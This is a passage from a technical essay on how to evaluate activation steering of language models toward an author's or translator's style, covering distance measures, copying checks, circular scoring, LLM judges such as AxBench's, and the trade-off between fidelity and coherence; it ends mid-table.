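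A low accuracy can mislead as well, because it may come from a poor classifier. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) describes a trade-off in which more training texts make a better classifier and more test texts make a more precise estimate. With 20 exemplars and 20 outputs, an even split leaves 20 texts for training and 20 for testing. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) bounds the variance in accuracy from a test set of N items at 1/(4N). Here that gives a standard deviation of up to 11 points, so an accuracy of 65% would be unremarkable even if the two distributions were identical. Reducing the standard deviation to 2 points takes 625 test texts. Accuracy also varies between training runs.

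### Precision and coverage

All these scores combine two kinds of failure, since outputs can fall outside the author's range or fail to cover it. Precision is the share of outputs that resemble some exemplar, and recall, or coverage, is the share of exemplars that resemble some output. The model that writes only dialogue has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 50%, which makes its fault much clearer than a MAUVE score of 0.28 or 0.89 does.

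To measure precision with embeddings, an evaluator can draw a circle around each exemplar that reaches, say, its third-nearest exemplar, and count the outputs that land inside any circle. Drawing the circles around the outputs instead and counting the exemplars inside them measures coverage. With few exemplars the circles are large, and an exemplar far from the rest gets a huge circle that many bad outputs may land in.

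Franca and Tong separate the two failures without embeddings. They fit a text compressor to each set and count how many extra bits per byte it needs for the other set. If the compressor fitted to the exemplars needs many extra bits for the outputs, the outputs are unlike the exemplars. If the compressor fitted to the outputs needs many extra bits for the exemplars, the outputs lack some of the exemplars' variety. For one trained model, ELF-M, the excess was only 0.050 bits per byte in the first direction but 0.181 in the second, so its texts looked realistic but didn't cover the range of real ones. For Plaid, the two figures were similar, at 0.075 and 0.085.

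The compressor predicts each character from roughly the two before it, so it is sensitive to spelling, punctuation and common words but not to how a paragraph develops. Franca and Tong also fitted it to 512 documents, far more than most sets of examples contain.

Low coverage can come from the input passages rather than the steering. A model that translates a chapter of conversation will produce mostly dialogue, as the translator would have. For a fair test, the model has to translate the same kinds of passage as the translator did in the exemplars.

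### Deciding what counts as close

Two sets drawn from the same distribution can be far apart on these measures, so an evaluator needs to know how far apart the author's own pages are. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to synthetic data, recommends first computing MAUVE between two separate parts of the real data, because even those may not score 1.

*GEMCo* also keeps subject matter from distorting the comparison. It covers 325 counselling turns, each with a real counsellor's reply, a reply from a model fine-tuned on the stand-in data and a reply from the same kind of model off the shelf. It splits the conversations into two halves and compares the human replies in the first half with three sets from the second: the human replies, the fine-tuned model's and the off-the-shelf model's. No model reply is compared with the human reply to the same turn, so neither model gains an advantage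 from shared content. The comparison between the two sets of human replies serves as the ceiling.

For *Pinocchio*, the evaluator could compare half of the first translator's held-out paragraphs with three versions of the other half: the first translator's, the second translator's and the steered model's. Suppose the MMD² values are 0.02 for the first translator, 0.08 for the second and 0.05 for the steered model. The 0.05 would mean little by itself, but it is halfway between the two translators' values. All the sets must be the same size, so twenty held-out paragraphs give only ten per set.

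A permutation test shows whether a distance is larger than chance would produce. The evaluator takes the following steps:

1. Compute the distance between the exemplars and the outputs.
2. Mix all the texts together and deal them at random into two sets of the original sizes.
3. Compute the distance again, and repeat steps 2 and 3 perhaps a thousand times.
4. Find the share of the shuffled distances that are at least as large as the real one, counting the real one among them. This is the p-value.

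This accounts for the small-sample bias because the shuffled sets have it too. In the 768-dimensional example, shuffling would also give gaps of about 77, so the evaluator wouldn't mistake 77 for a real difference.

Very small sets can't produce convincing p-values. Three exemplars and three outputs divide into two groups of three in only ten ways, so p can't fall below 0.1. Shuffling also assumes that the texts are independent. If all the exemplars come from one chapter, a significant result may reflect that chapter rather than the author. As with human readers, a test may find no difference only because it used too few texts.

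### The choice of embedding

A distance between embeddings reflects only the differences that the embedding represents. If the embedding doesn't represent punctuation, outputs with no semicolons will be at distance 0 from examples by an author who uses them often, provided everything else matches. If it represents subject matter strongly, pages about a puppet and pages about a Viennese lieutenant will be far apart even if the same translator produced both.

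Kornhardt and colleagues showed that such distances depend on subject matter. They started with a mixture of world news and sports articles, and the distance from that mixture rose both when they removed the sports articles and when they added articles on two other topics. This sensitivity is useful if the mix of topics is part of the target, but it causes error if the target is a translator's manner. Matching the passages or using a style embedding should reduce that error.

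Franca and Tong ranked 16 text generators using four measures (MAUVE, the Fréchet distance, MMD and energy distance, a relative of MMD) and five embedding models. With the embedding model fixed, the four measures gave almost the same ranking (average rank correlation 0.97). Changing the embedding model moved some generators many places. ELF-M, for example, went from second to ninth. Four of the 16 generators were nonsense programs like the token list, which are easy to rank last, so the measures may agree somewhat less on realistic systems.

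Reporting four measures on one embedding adds little evidence beyond reporting one. It is better to use one measure on several embeddings chosen in advance, such as one trained on general text and one trained to identify authors.

### When copying scores best

A steered model that copies the twenty examples gets perfect scores: a Fréchet distance of 0, a MAUVE of 1, and 100% precision and coverage. Twenty new pages by the real author would score worse, because small samples from the same distribution differ by chance. A Fréchet distance well below the one between two halves of the author's pages is therefore a warning sign of copying.

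The same problem arises in image personalisation, where a model receives a few photographs of a person or object and must show it in new scenes. *MaSC* (2026) traces the standard protocol to DreamBooth, which measured fidelity by the similarity between the generated image and the reference images. In *Finer-Personalization Rank* (2025), models that reproduced large parts of the reference image got almost perfect identity scores, and the paper advises against using such scores alone. Training on a reward of this kind can cause the copying, as in *PSR* (2025), where rewarding subject consistency led to copy-and-paste images unless the researchers combined it with other rewards.

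*AnyPhoto* (2026) addresses this by measuring similarity to a different photograph of the same people that the model never received. It also reports a copy-paste score, which is higher when the generated face is closer to the reference photograph than to the unseen one. For steered text, the exemplars used for steering correspond to the reference photographs, and the held-out exemplars correspond to the unseen one.

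In a nearest-neighbour check, the evaluator measures the distance from each output to the closest example used for steering, then does the same for each held-out example. If an author's held-out pages are typically 0.40 from their nearest steering example and the outputs are 0.15 from theirs, the outputs are closer to the steering examples than the author's other pages are, which suggests copying.

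An n-gram check looks for runs of n words that an output shares with the exemplars. A 100-word paragraph contains 93 runs of eight words, and a copied 20-word sentence accounts for 13 of them, or 14%. Authors repeat some phrases, so held-out exemplars again give the normal rate. This check is easy to interpret but can miss a copy with every sixth word changed. The nearest-neighbour check is more likely to catch such a copy, but it can also flag an original page that only shares a subject with an exemplar.

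A steering vector averages over all the exemplars, so steering is less likely than putting an exemplar in the prompt to make the model copy whole sentences. But the model may have seen a published translation in training, and steering toward the translator could make it reproduce that text. The evaluator should check whether any eight-word runs in the outputs appear anywhere in the published book, including the held-out pages. Independent translations of the same passage will share some runs, so the overlap between the two human translators shows how much to expect.

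## When the same examples define and score the target

Copying the examples gets a perfect score, which is an extreme case of circularity: the steering and the scorer depend on each other or on a shared source, so the score can rise without the steering improving. Milder cases are harder to notice because the outputs may be original and the evaluator may even have held out some examples. The steering and the scorer can share any of five things.

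| What they share | Example | What can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The same twenty paragraphs go into the vector and into the judge's prompt | Accidents of those twenty paragraphs |
| Source | The scorer learns from other paragraphs of the same book | Traits of the book |
| Internal representation | The score is a reading of the steered model's own activations | The steering itself, whatever the text says |
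| A language model | One model writes the exemplars and judges the outputs | That model's habits and its idea of the target |
| Settings | The evaluator keeps the strength that the final scorer rates highest | Luck, and the scorer's errors |

### A score that rises whatever the text says

A shared representation is the easiest form to work out exactly. Suppose an evaluator scores a steered output by projecting the model's activations onto the steering vector v, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. An activation h scores h · v. Steering changes h to h + αv, so the new score is

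(h + αv) · v = h · v + α‖v‖²

where ‖v‖² is the sum of the squares of v's entries. The score rises by α‖v‖² for every activation. The text doesn't appear in the formula, so a good imitation and a page of gibberish gain the same amount.

In the earlier example, v = (3, −1), the exemplars averaged (4, 1) and the default output was at (1, 2). The exemplars score 11 and the default output scores 1. Since ‖v‖² is 10, steering with α = 1 raises the output's score to 11, and α = 2 raises it to 21, almost twice the exemplars' score.

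In AxBench, Wu and colleagues project onto a vector to detect a concept in existing text, and add the same vector to steer. Most of their vectors have length 1, so steering with strength α would raise the detection score by exactly α. They avoid this circularity by having a language model judge the steered outputs, and their results show that a detection score would have revealed little about steering. Plain subtraction had a detection AUC of 0.942 and a steering score of 0.239 out of 2. A linear probe (a simple classifier fitted to activations) detected concepts almost as well, at 0.940, but its steering score was only 0.098.

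The same problem can be harder to notice. An evaluator might read a layer after the steered one, but each layer adds its result to the activation it receives, which leaves much of αv in place. Or the evaluator might fit a separate probe with its own direction w. Steering then raises the probe's score by α(v · w), which is positive whenever v and w point partly the same way, as they probably will if both came from the same exemplars.

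A safer procedure is to feed the finished text to the unsteered model and project its activations onto v. Steering can then raise the score only by changing the text. But any fault in v still affects both steering and scoring. If the exemplars were mostly dialogue, v will push the model toward dialogue and give dialogue a high score.

Scalena and colleagues applied probes to steered activations, having trained the probes on prompts containing twenty examples. For Gemma 2 2B, the probes gave an average probability of "human" of 0.94 for paragraphs whose classifier label steering had flipped from machine to human, and 0.07 for paragraphs that stayed machine. The 0.94 alone is weak evidence, because steering pushes activations roughly toward what the probes detect. The gap between the groups is better evidence, since the same method steered both. But the groups are based on the classifier's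 labels, so the gap shows that the probes agree with the classifier without establishing that either is right about the translator.

### Noise that separates perfectly

Using the same examples to define and score the target can produce a high score even when the examples have nothing in common. Suppose there are 20 examples and 20 contrast texts, and each text's activation is 1,000 independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Both sets come from the same distribution, so there is no target to find.

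The two averages still differ by chance, as in the Fréchet example, and the difference vector m has a squared length of about 1,000 × 2/20, or 100. Now project the 40 texts onto m. The gap between the two groups' average scores is

(exemplar average − contrast average) · m = ‖m‖² ≈ 100

Within each group, the texts' scores have a standard deviation of about 10, the length of m. The group averages are ten standard deviations apart, so a threshold halfway between them sorts all 40 texts correctly. New texts from either group score 0 on average, with about the same standard deviation, so that threshold sorts them correctly half the time.

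More texts shrink the illusion slowly.

| Texts in each set | Gap between groups | Spread | Accuracy on its own texts | Accuracy on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 10 | 100% | 50% |
| 200 | 10 | 3.2 | 94% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 69% | 50% |

The effect is usually weaker than this in real activations, because they contain some signal and many of their dimensions move together. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues still guard against it by compressing the activations to a few dimensions before fitting the classifier that decides when to steer. They point out that with few examples and many dimensions, a linear classifier can separate its training data on noise alone. With 10 dimensions instead of 1,000, the gap in the noise example would be only about one standard deviation.

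*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared 36 datasets of behaviours and found that steering was more reliable when the positive and negative examples were better separated along the steering direction. An evaluator could use this separation to predict which targets will be easy to steer toward, but should measure it on held-out texts. When measured on the same texts used to compute the direction, the noise example looks three times better separated with 20 texts per set than with 200, so a ranking based on such figures would favour the targets with the fewest texts.

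The choice of examples can also raise the measured separation. *Genesis Steering* (2026) built vectors for refusing requests from different thirds of a pool of examples. Random thirds gave nearly the same direction as the whole pool. Thirds selected by scores that estimate whether a text was in the model's training data gave directions that differed more. One of these selected thirds still separated the two kinds of example better than the whole pool did (a d′ of 3.57 against 3.29), even though its vector represented the pool less faithfully.

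### Double dipping

Neuroscientists call this mistake double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* defines it as using the same data twice, first to characterise the variables and then to draw conclusions from them. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of memory, credits the warning against it to Kriegeskorte and others, whose best-known paper on it dates from 2009.

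Its example is a study in which a manipulation has no overall effect on a group of neurons. The researchers then split the neurons by their activity beforehand and find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones quieter. Suppose every neuron really fires 10 times a second and each measurement is off by a few. Neurons measured at 8 beforehand and neurons measured at 12 will both average 10 afterwards, so measurement error alone makes the first group look more active and the second group look quieter.

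Flip rates carry the same risk. Scalena and colleagues' P FLIP ignores paragraphs that change from the target translator to "machine". *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), which steers models toward or away from calling an outside tool, measures a similar rate on examples selected because the unsteered model made the opposite choice. If generation involves randomness, some of these examples would flip without steering, and running the unsteered model a second time shows how many.

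Double dipping can also happen gradually. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* quotes a study in which researchers chose the time windows for analysis after inspecting the brain waves they wanted to compare. More often, according to the catalogue, researchers alternate for months between looking at the data and testing them, until they lose track of which came first. Someone who tries a few layers, reads some outputs, adjusts α and looks again is doing the same thing.

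### A judge that reads the method's own examples

Cho and colleagues had twelve texts by each author. They gave seven to TICL as training examples, used two to choose between versions of its prompt, and kept three for testing. The test tasks were new to TICL, but the judge's five reference examples came from the seven training texts, so the judge compared each imitation with texts TICL had already been given.

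Suppose a student opens one essay in ten with a question, but three of the five reference essays happen to open that way. The imitator will probably open with questions too often, and the judge, reading the same essays, will probably see this as the student's style. The student's real essay for the test task will most likely open some other way, so the judge will think it less typical. An author has hundreds of such habits, so a few are bound to be over-represented in any seven texts, just as chance differences add up over 1,000 dimensions.

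Scoring imitations against the same examples they learned from gives them an advantage over the author's own texts, which might explain part of Claude's win rates above 50%. This probably matters less when the judge compares two imitation methods that learned from the same seven texts, although the one that follows them more closely still has an advantage. Cho and colleagues' check of the judge on genuine texts doesn't reveal the problem, because none of those texts was modelled on the reference examples.

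To avoid this overlap, the judge could compare each imitation with the author's other two test texts. Based on the published accuracy with one and three references, its accuracy would probably fall from about 90% to about 80%.

### One model as writer and judge

In AxBench, GPT-4o mini wrote the 72 positive training examples for each concept. Wu and colleagues use the same term for this writer and the judge, so the two appear to be the same model. The negative examples came from the Gemma model they meant to steer. The two sets therefore differ in both the concept and whatever distinguishes GPT-4o mini's prose from Gemma's. If steering makes Gemma write more like GPT-4o mini, a GPT-4o mini judge may score the result higher for reasons unrelated to the concept.

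There is some evidence of such traces in the data. A classifier that only counts words reached a detection AUC of 0.914, close to the best methods, and Wu and colleagues say that it exploits statistical biases in text generated by language models. Some of its success must come from the concept's own vocabulary, since a text about the Golden Gate Bridge will usually contain "bridge". The dependence doesn't necessarily favour steering, because a language model also wrote the prompts for the prompting baseline, which beat every steering method.

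When the target is a translator, people wrote the exemplars, so this problem doesn't arise unless the evaluator uses a language model to add imitations to a small exemplar set or to write the contrast set, and then uses the same model to judge the outputs.

### Other pages of the same book

Scalena and colleagues used different paragraphs of the same novel for steering and for the classifier. In both cases, they treated the steered model's default translations as "not the target", so any push away from that default tends to raise the human-likeness score.

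A test on new items from the same source can make steering look more general than it is. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) built vectors for traits such as honesty from a set of multiple-choice questions. Moderate steering moved Llama 3's answers in the intended direction on held-out questions from the same set, but the vectors had no obvious effect on 540 newly written questions resembling what users might ask. The scoring also differed. The first test counted answers, while the second multiplied ratings for behaviour and coherence, so a loss of coherence may have hidden some change in behaviour. Llama 3 70B gave the ratings, including those for its own steered outputs.

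Treating related texts from one source as independent also overstates how much evidence there is. Statisticians call this pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

The translators' test sets contain 830 paragraphs but only seven books. If results for two paragraphs of the same book have a correlation of just 0.05, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (119 − 1) × 0.05, or 6.9, where 119 is the average number of test paragraphs per book. The 830 paragraphs are equivalent to about 120 independent ones, and the standard error of a flip rate near 0.28 grows from 0.016 to 0.041. The larger error applies when predicting results on other books. Comparisons between two methods on the same paragraphs are less affected, because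 a book tends to affect both methods.

### Settings that the final scorer picked

Reporting the best of many settings inflates the result even if every setting is equally good. AxBench tries 14 steering strengths on ten instructions per concept. Suppose all 14 have the same true score and the ratings vary between instructions with a standard deviation of 0.6. The average over ten instructions then has a standard deviation of 0.19, and the highest of 14 such averages will be about 0.32 too high. That exceeds the score of plain subtraction (0.239). Averaging over 500 concepts wouldn't remove the error, because the selection inflates every concept's score.

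Wu and colleagues choose the steering strength on five of the instructions and score on the other five, so luck on the first half doesn't carry over to the score. The judge's errors still carry over because the same judge scores both halves. If it overrates text that mentions the concept in every sentence, its scores will favor the strength that produces such text, and it will overrate that text again on the other five instructions.

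Scalena and colleagues describe no such split for choosing α = 5, and they used the same classifier to choose it and to give the final scores. Luck probably added little to those scores. With about 1,660 translations per setting, chance would shift the average score for the intended translator by about 0.01, so the score for the best of ten strengths would be at most about 0.015 too high. Using the same classifier for both is a larger concern, because it sometimes labelled gibberish as human.

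The tuning was also uneven. The strength for plain subtraction (α = 2) came from earlier research, whereas Scalena and colleagues tried many strengths for their own method. A fair comparison would give each method the same number of trials on the same paragraphs, and the validation paragraphs were available for this.

TICL used a language-model judge on separate validation tasks to choose its prompt version. Without this step, GPT-4o's win rate against the real authors on student texts fell from 31% to 22.5%, close to the 21% for ordinary prompting with examples. Claude's fell only from 54.5% to 54%. The step may have found better prompts for GPT-4o, or prompts that suited the judge. A second kind of judge would help tell which.

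OPRO selected its prompts using a style embedding. When the language-model judge scored them instead, they did worse than unoptimised prompts without examples in all eight comparisons.

### Training on the distance itself

Some methods build the dependence into training. One version of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues' method learns a multiplier and an offset for every dimension of every steered layer, so that the steered activations have nearly the same distribution as the target examples' activations. It does this by minimising a Wasserstein distance, the sorted-list comparison described earlier, separately for each dimension.

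With 1,000 dimensions, this gives 2,000 adjustable numbers per layer, and twenty exemplars supply only twenty values per dimension to fit them. In the noise example, an offset equal to m moves the average of the contrast texts used for fitting exactly onto the exemplars' average, reducing the squared distance from about 100 to 0. But for new outputs and new exemplars, the same offset increases the squared distance between the averages from about 100 to about 200.

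A low training distance therefore shows only that the optimisation worked. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues judge their method by other measures, including how toxic the output is. AxBench includes a vector trained directly to make the exemplars more probable. On new instructions, the judge gave this method an average of 0.026 out of 2, the lowest of all the methods. Overfitting could explain that score, but so could a poor fit.

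### Splitting by source and choosing settings inside the split

The remedy for shared items and sources is to split the examples into groups that differ in whatever the target should not depend on, then define the target with one group and score it with another. Each added difference between the groups rules out another explanation for a high score.

| Where the scoring exemplars come from | What could still explain a high score |
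|---|---|
| The steering exemplars themselves | Copying, or accidents of those pages |
| Other pages of the same chapter | The scene and its characters |
| Other chapters of the same book | How the translator handled this one book |
| Another book by the same translator | Habits that many translators share |

The last row needs a competing target, such as the second translator. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) uses a competing-target test, in which the evaluator builds a matching vector for the competing target and scores both vectors' outputs for both targets.

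Settings need a split of their own. Suppose a publisher has five pages from each of four books by the translator. Nested selection works like this:

1. Set one book aside.
2. For each candidate layer and strength, build the vector from two of the other three books and score its outputs against the third. Rotate until each of the three has served for scoring.
3. Keep the best layer and strength, rebuild the vector from all three books, and score it once against the book set aside.
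4. Repeat with each of the other books set aside, and average the four results.

With three layers and five strengths, this takes 15 × 3 × 4 = 180 trial runs plus four final runs. Different rounds may end up with different strengths, so the average describes the procedure rather than any single vector.

Choosing the layer on all twenty pages and then rotating only the pages that build the vector is a mistake, because every test page has already influenced the choice of layer. *Classification of drug-naive children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from typical development controls*, which classifies children from brain scans, avoided the equivalent error by selecting brain features again within every training set. It also warns that training and testing on data from one centre may limit how well a classifier generalises, which is another form of the same-book problem.

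If the exemplars are too few for this, the evaluator can tune on other targets. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, turned one-sentence descriptions of concepts into control signals for their model, using a correction fitted on one set of concepts and tested on others. On the held-out concepts, the correction raised the similarity between the predicted signal and one fitted to labelled text from 0.03 to 0.41. Memorising the training concepts can't explain that gain, though 0.41 is still far from a match. An evaluator could similarly choose the layer and strength on several other translators, fix them, and use all twenty pages for building the vector and scoring. The strength that suits the others may not be the best one for this translator.

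The final scorer should also differ from the one used for selection, and should read only the text. A classifier could choose the steering strength, and human readers or a judge from another model family could do the final scoring. Using a different family removes the most direct dependence, but models trained on much of the same web text may still share preferences.

### What the scorer has to share with the steering

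When only examples define the target, the scorer has nothing else to learn from, so an independent scorer might seem impossible.

A simple model shows which part of the dependence is necessary. In this model, each exemplar's activation is the sum of what the translator always does, what is specific to the book, and noise specific to the page. We build the vector v from one set of texts and a scorer's direction w from another. Steering then raises the score by α(v · w). If the three parts are unrelated, each contributes to v · w only when the vector and the scorer share it.

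Suppose the translator's part has a squared length of 30, the book's part has a squared length of 40, and the noise is the same as in the earlier example, with 20 exemplars and 20 contrast texts.

| What the vector and the scorer share | Translator | Book | Noise | Score gained per unit of α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All exemplars and contrast texts | 30 | 40 | 100 | 170 |
| The contrast texts and the book | 30 | 40 | 50 | 120 |
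| Only the book | 30 | 40 | 0 | 70 |
| Only the translator | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Every row includes the 30. This part of the dependence is harmless because it comes from the target, and a scorer without it couldn't recognise the translator. The rest comes from the particular sample, and the evaluator can remove it by splitting the examples, without defining the target any further. The contrast texts need splitting too, because reusing them alone adds 50.

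Some reuse of the same data is also harmless. *Neural representations of situations and mental states* selected brain features and analysed them on the same recordings. It argues that this caused no bias because its conclusions depended on separate ratings that were not used in the selection. Similarly, an evaluator can choose α with a scorer that checks readability and ignores style. This avoids the inflated style score that would come from picking the α that happened to score best on style.

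Circularity also usually pushes scores up, so a low score from a circular test is still informative. Scalena and colleagues' steering benefited from the same book, the same contrast and a favourable choice of layer, but the average probability for the intended translator did not exceed 0.38 with any method. Independent tests would probably not have raised that figure.

If the publisher has only one book by the translator, nobody can separate the 30 from the 40. The evaluator can then state the target more narrowly, as the first translator's manner in *Pinocchio*. The book's contribution then counts as part of the target, and other chapters of *Pinocchio* are the right test. The score doesn't measure how the steering would handle another novel.

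## Reporting target fidelity together with coherence and content preservation

A fidelity score can be misleading even when it comes from an independent scorer using fresh exemplars, because stronger steering usually raises it. A publisher wants pages that sound like the first translator, read well and still tell the story of *Pinocchio*. A method that makes the pages sound more like the translator but read worse and lose the story may be no improvement, so evaluators need to measure coherence and content preservation on the same outputs.

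### What stronger steering costs

Steering adds the same αv to every activation, whatever the passage is about. Take v = (3, −1) again, and suppose two passages give the activations (1, 2) and (2, −1), which are at right angles. With α = 10 they become (31, −8) and (32, −11), which point in almost the same direction (their cosine is 0.997). The difference between them is unchanged, but it is now only about a tenth as long as the activations. Most current models rescale an activation to a standard length before each layer uses it, which shrinks that difference and leaves the layer with much less to distinguish the passages by. A scorer that measures only the target may not detect this loss, as happened when classifiers labelled gibberish as human.

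Wu and colleagues plotted this trade-off in AxBench. As steering strength increased, answers became less relevant to the instruction with every method. The concept kept getting stronger when they steered later layers, but with earlier layers it got stronger and then weaker, so too much steering can also reduce target fidelity.

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas measured the side effects of steering without a judge, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering. The divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical. When they steered the main activations, it rose quickly while task success improved less and less. Steering the attention queries, which determine what each token looks up in the rest of the text, gave similar control with much less divergence. But a perfect switch to the first translator's manner would also change the next-token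 probabilities, so high divergence doesn't necessarily indicate damage.

### How AxBench scores an output

The steered model answers each of a concept's ten instructions at all 14 strengths, in up to 128 tokens. GPT-4o mini then rates every answer 0, 1 or 2 in three separate requests:

- The concept score depends on the concept's name and the answer. An answer gets 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it appears minimally or awkwardly, and 2 if it is fully and naturally present. The prompt tells the judge to ignore grammar and logic.
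- The instruct score depends on the instruction and the answer, and rates only whether their topics are related.
- The fluency score depends on the answer alone.

Wu and colleagues have the judge write an explanation before each rating, which worked much better in their trials than asking for the rating directly. They also tried scoring everything with a single prompt, but the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. They added the fluency score because a model could otherwise score well with disconnected fragments related to the concept and the instruction.

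The overall score of an answer is the harmonic mean of its concept score C, instruct score I and fluency score F:

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any of the three is 0

An answer can therefore score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Plain subtraction averaged 0.239 on the benchmark, and since every nonzero score is at least 1, at most 24% of its answers can have scored above 0 on all three ratings. Prompting averaged 0.894, so between 45% and 89% of its answers did.

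There is little evidence on whether people would agree with the judge. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reused the benchmark to argue that sparse autoencoders steer better than Wu and colleagues had found. In their small trial, Danish bachelor students tended to rate some of the scores higher than GPT-4o mini did. The trial gave no clear sign that the judge favoured particular steering methods, but it was too small to settle the question. Jørgensen and Hansen also found several answers that matched or nearly matched the concept but got a concept score of 0. People don't agree perfectly with one another either, as Xenos and colleagues' raters showed.

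One published example shows why it helps to read some of the rated texts. A model steered toward positive sentiment was asked to explain natural selection and wrote fluently about picnics and laughter. Its published ratings are 0 for the concept and 2 for relevance to the instruction, roughly the reverse of what a reader would give. The previous example has identical ratings, so this may be a copying error rather than the judge's mistake.

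### Combine the scores first, then average

Wu and colleagues combine the three ratings for each answer and only then average over answers. Reversing the order can produce a high score from useless outputs. Suppose a steered model writes two answers:

| Answer | Concept | Instruct | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On topic, full of the concept, unreadable | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| An ordinary answer without the concept | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
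| Average of the ratings above | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The correct average is 0, because neither answer is usable. Averaging the ratings first gives 1.2, which is higher than the 0.894 for prompting, the best method in the benchmark. A steering strength that ruins some answers and barely changes others would produce this mixture.

Researchers in text style transfer, which rewrites a text in another style while keeping its meaning, faced the same problem earlier. In *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) multiplied each sentence's scores for style accuracy, similarity in meaning to the input, and fluency, then averaged the products over sentences. Style and fluency each counted as either 0 or 1. A system that copies its input half the time and otherwise prints a random sentence by the target author would score about half on both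 style and meaning. Hardly any of its sentences would have both, so its joint score would be close to 0.

With graded scores, the product penalizes moderate faults more than the harmonic mean does. An output that scores 0.5 on all three measures gets 0.125 from the product and 0.5 from the harmonic mean.

### When there is no concept name

Only one of AxBench's three prompts, the one for the concept score, has a slot for the concept's name. How well that name describes the target matters a good deal. Jørgensen and Hansen took their labels from tags on Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and prompting scored clearly higher with these than with AxBench-style labels. They suspect the model understood the plainer labels better. A target defined only by examples has no label, so the protocol has to change in several places.

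Held-out exemplars replace the name. The scale needs new definitions because every text has a sentence rhythm, so "absent" and "awkwardly incorporated" don't apply to it. A 0 could mean that the output is no closer to the exemplars than the unsteered translation is, and a 2 that it is as close as the translator's own held-out pages. The instruction to ignore grammar has to be removed, since grammar may be part of the style. For a translation, the instruct score also has to check the content against the Italian, because a badly mistranslated paragraph about a puppet is still on the same topic as the original.

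If a classifier or similarity model supplies the fidelity score, the evaluator must rescale it to match the other two. Popp and colleagues' remedy works here too. If the unsteered translations average 0.08 and the translator's held-out pages average 0.80, an output at 0.38 has covered 42% of the distance. Outputs below 0.08 get negative scores, which the evaluator has to set to 0 before taking a harmonic mean. This inflates the average slightly, because chance variation above 0.08 still raises it but variation below 0.08 no longer lowers it. Scoring a second batch of unsteered translations with the same formula shows how high the average can get by chance.

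### One number, a curve, a floor or a table

A single combined number is the easiest result to compare, and it reflects losses in coherence and content preservation that a fidelity score misses. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, rated outputs on AxBench's three criteria from 0 to 4. When they steered Qwen 2.5 7B toward broad sentiments, a prompt with three examples and RePS, a trained steering vector, got the same average concept score of 2.93. The harmonic mean of the three criteria was 3.27 for the prompt and 2.76 for RePS, so steering did much more damage to the rest of the output for the same amount of sentiment.

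But a single number doesn't show what went wrong. In AxBench, an answer rated 1 once and 2 twice scores 1.5 whichever rating is the low one, although a publisher would probably forgive a slightly stiff sentence sooner than a mistranslation. Averaging over targets also hides failures. On Gemma 2 9B, plain subtraction had a harmonic mean of 2.76 for Xu and colleagues' broadest targets and 0.07 for their narrowest, such as always including "(i.e.,". RePS fell from 2.94 to 1.72, while prompting stayed near 3. A translator's style consists partly of similarly small surface habits, so a report should break fidelity down by kind of habit where it can.

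To show the whole trade-off, the evaluator runs each method at many strengths and plots fidelity against degradation. One method is clearly better than another if it causes less degradation at every level of fidelity. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of such curves, covering 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. It defines degradation as the average loss on eleven measures, including fluency, relevance to the instruction, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and the handling of harmful requests. Every activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had higher average degradation.

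*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) introduces one of those methods, A-PSR. Heyman and Vandeputte noticed that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token. A-PSR therefore learns a steering strength for each token. They report that their methods compare favourably with prompting on AxBench, and Yang and colleagues agree that A-PSR comes out ahead on the AxBench scores. Yang and colleagues also find that A-PSR raises the concept score by 1.2 to 1.3 points out of 2 but lowers the eleven other measures by an average of 11% to 12% of their range.

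Averaging the losses across eleven abilities can hide damage to one of them. A method that destroyed one ability and left the other ten unchanged would score only 1/11, or about 0.09. Gains also cancel losses, so a method that harms one ability and improves another could average 0.

A coherence floor turns a curve back into one number. The evaluator fixes a minimum coherence and reports the highest fidelity each method reaches without going below it. Heyman and Vandeputte found that their methods' advantage over other steering methods was largest when they looked only at highly coherent outputs. The ranking can depend on where the floor is, though. Suppose two methods give these results at different strengths:

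| Method | Fidelity at coherence 0.92 | Fidelity at coherence 0.87 | Fidelity at coherence 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Method A wins with no floor or a floor of 0.90, but method B wins with a floor of 0.85, so the evaluator should fix the floor before seeing any results. The coherence of the translator's own pages is a natural starting point for the floor.

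The floor should also apply to the outputs as a whole. If the evaluator discards incoherent outputs and scores only the rest, a method that makes four in five outputs incoherent can still get an excellent score. When filtering is unavoidable, the report needs to give the share of outputs that were kept.

The remaining option is to report all the scores side by side. The table shows some of Yang and colleagues' results for Gemma 2 2B on 50 concepts. Each score is on a scale of 0 to 2, and the table gives its change from the unsteered model. In each cell, the first figure is for English prompts and the second is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts.

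| Method | Concept gained | Instruction relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
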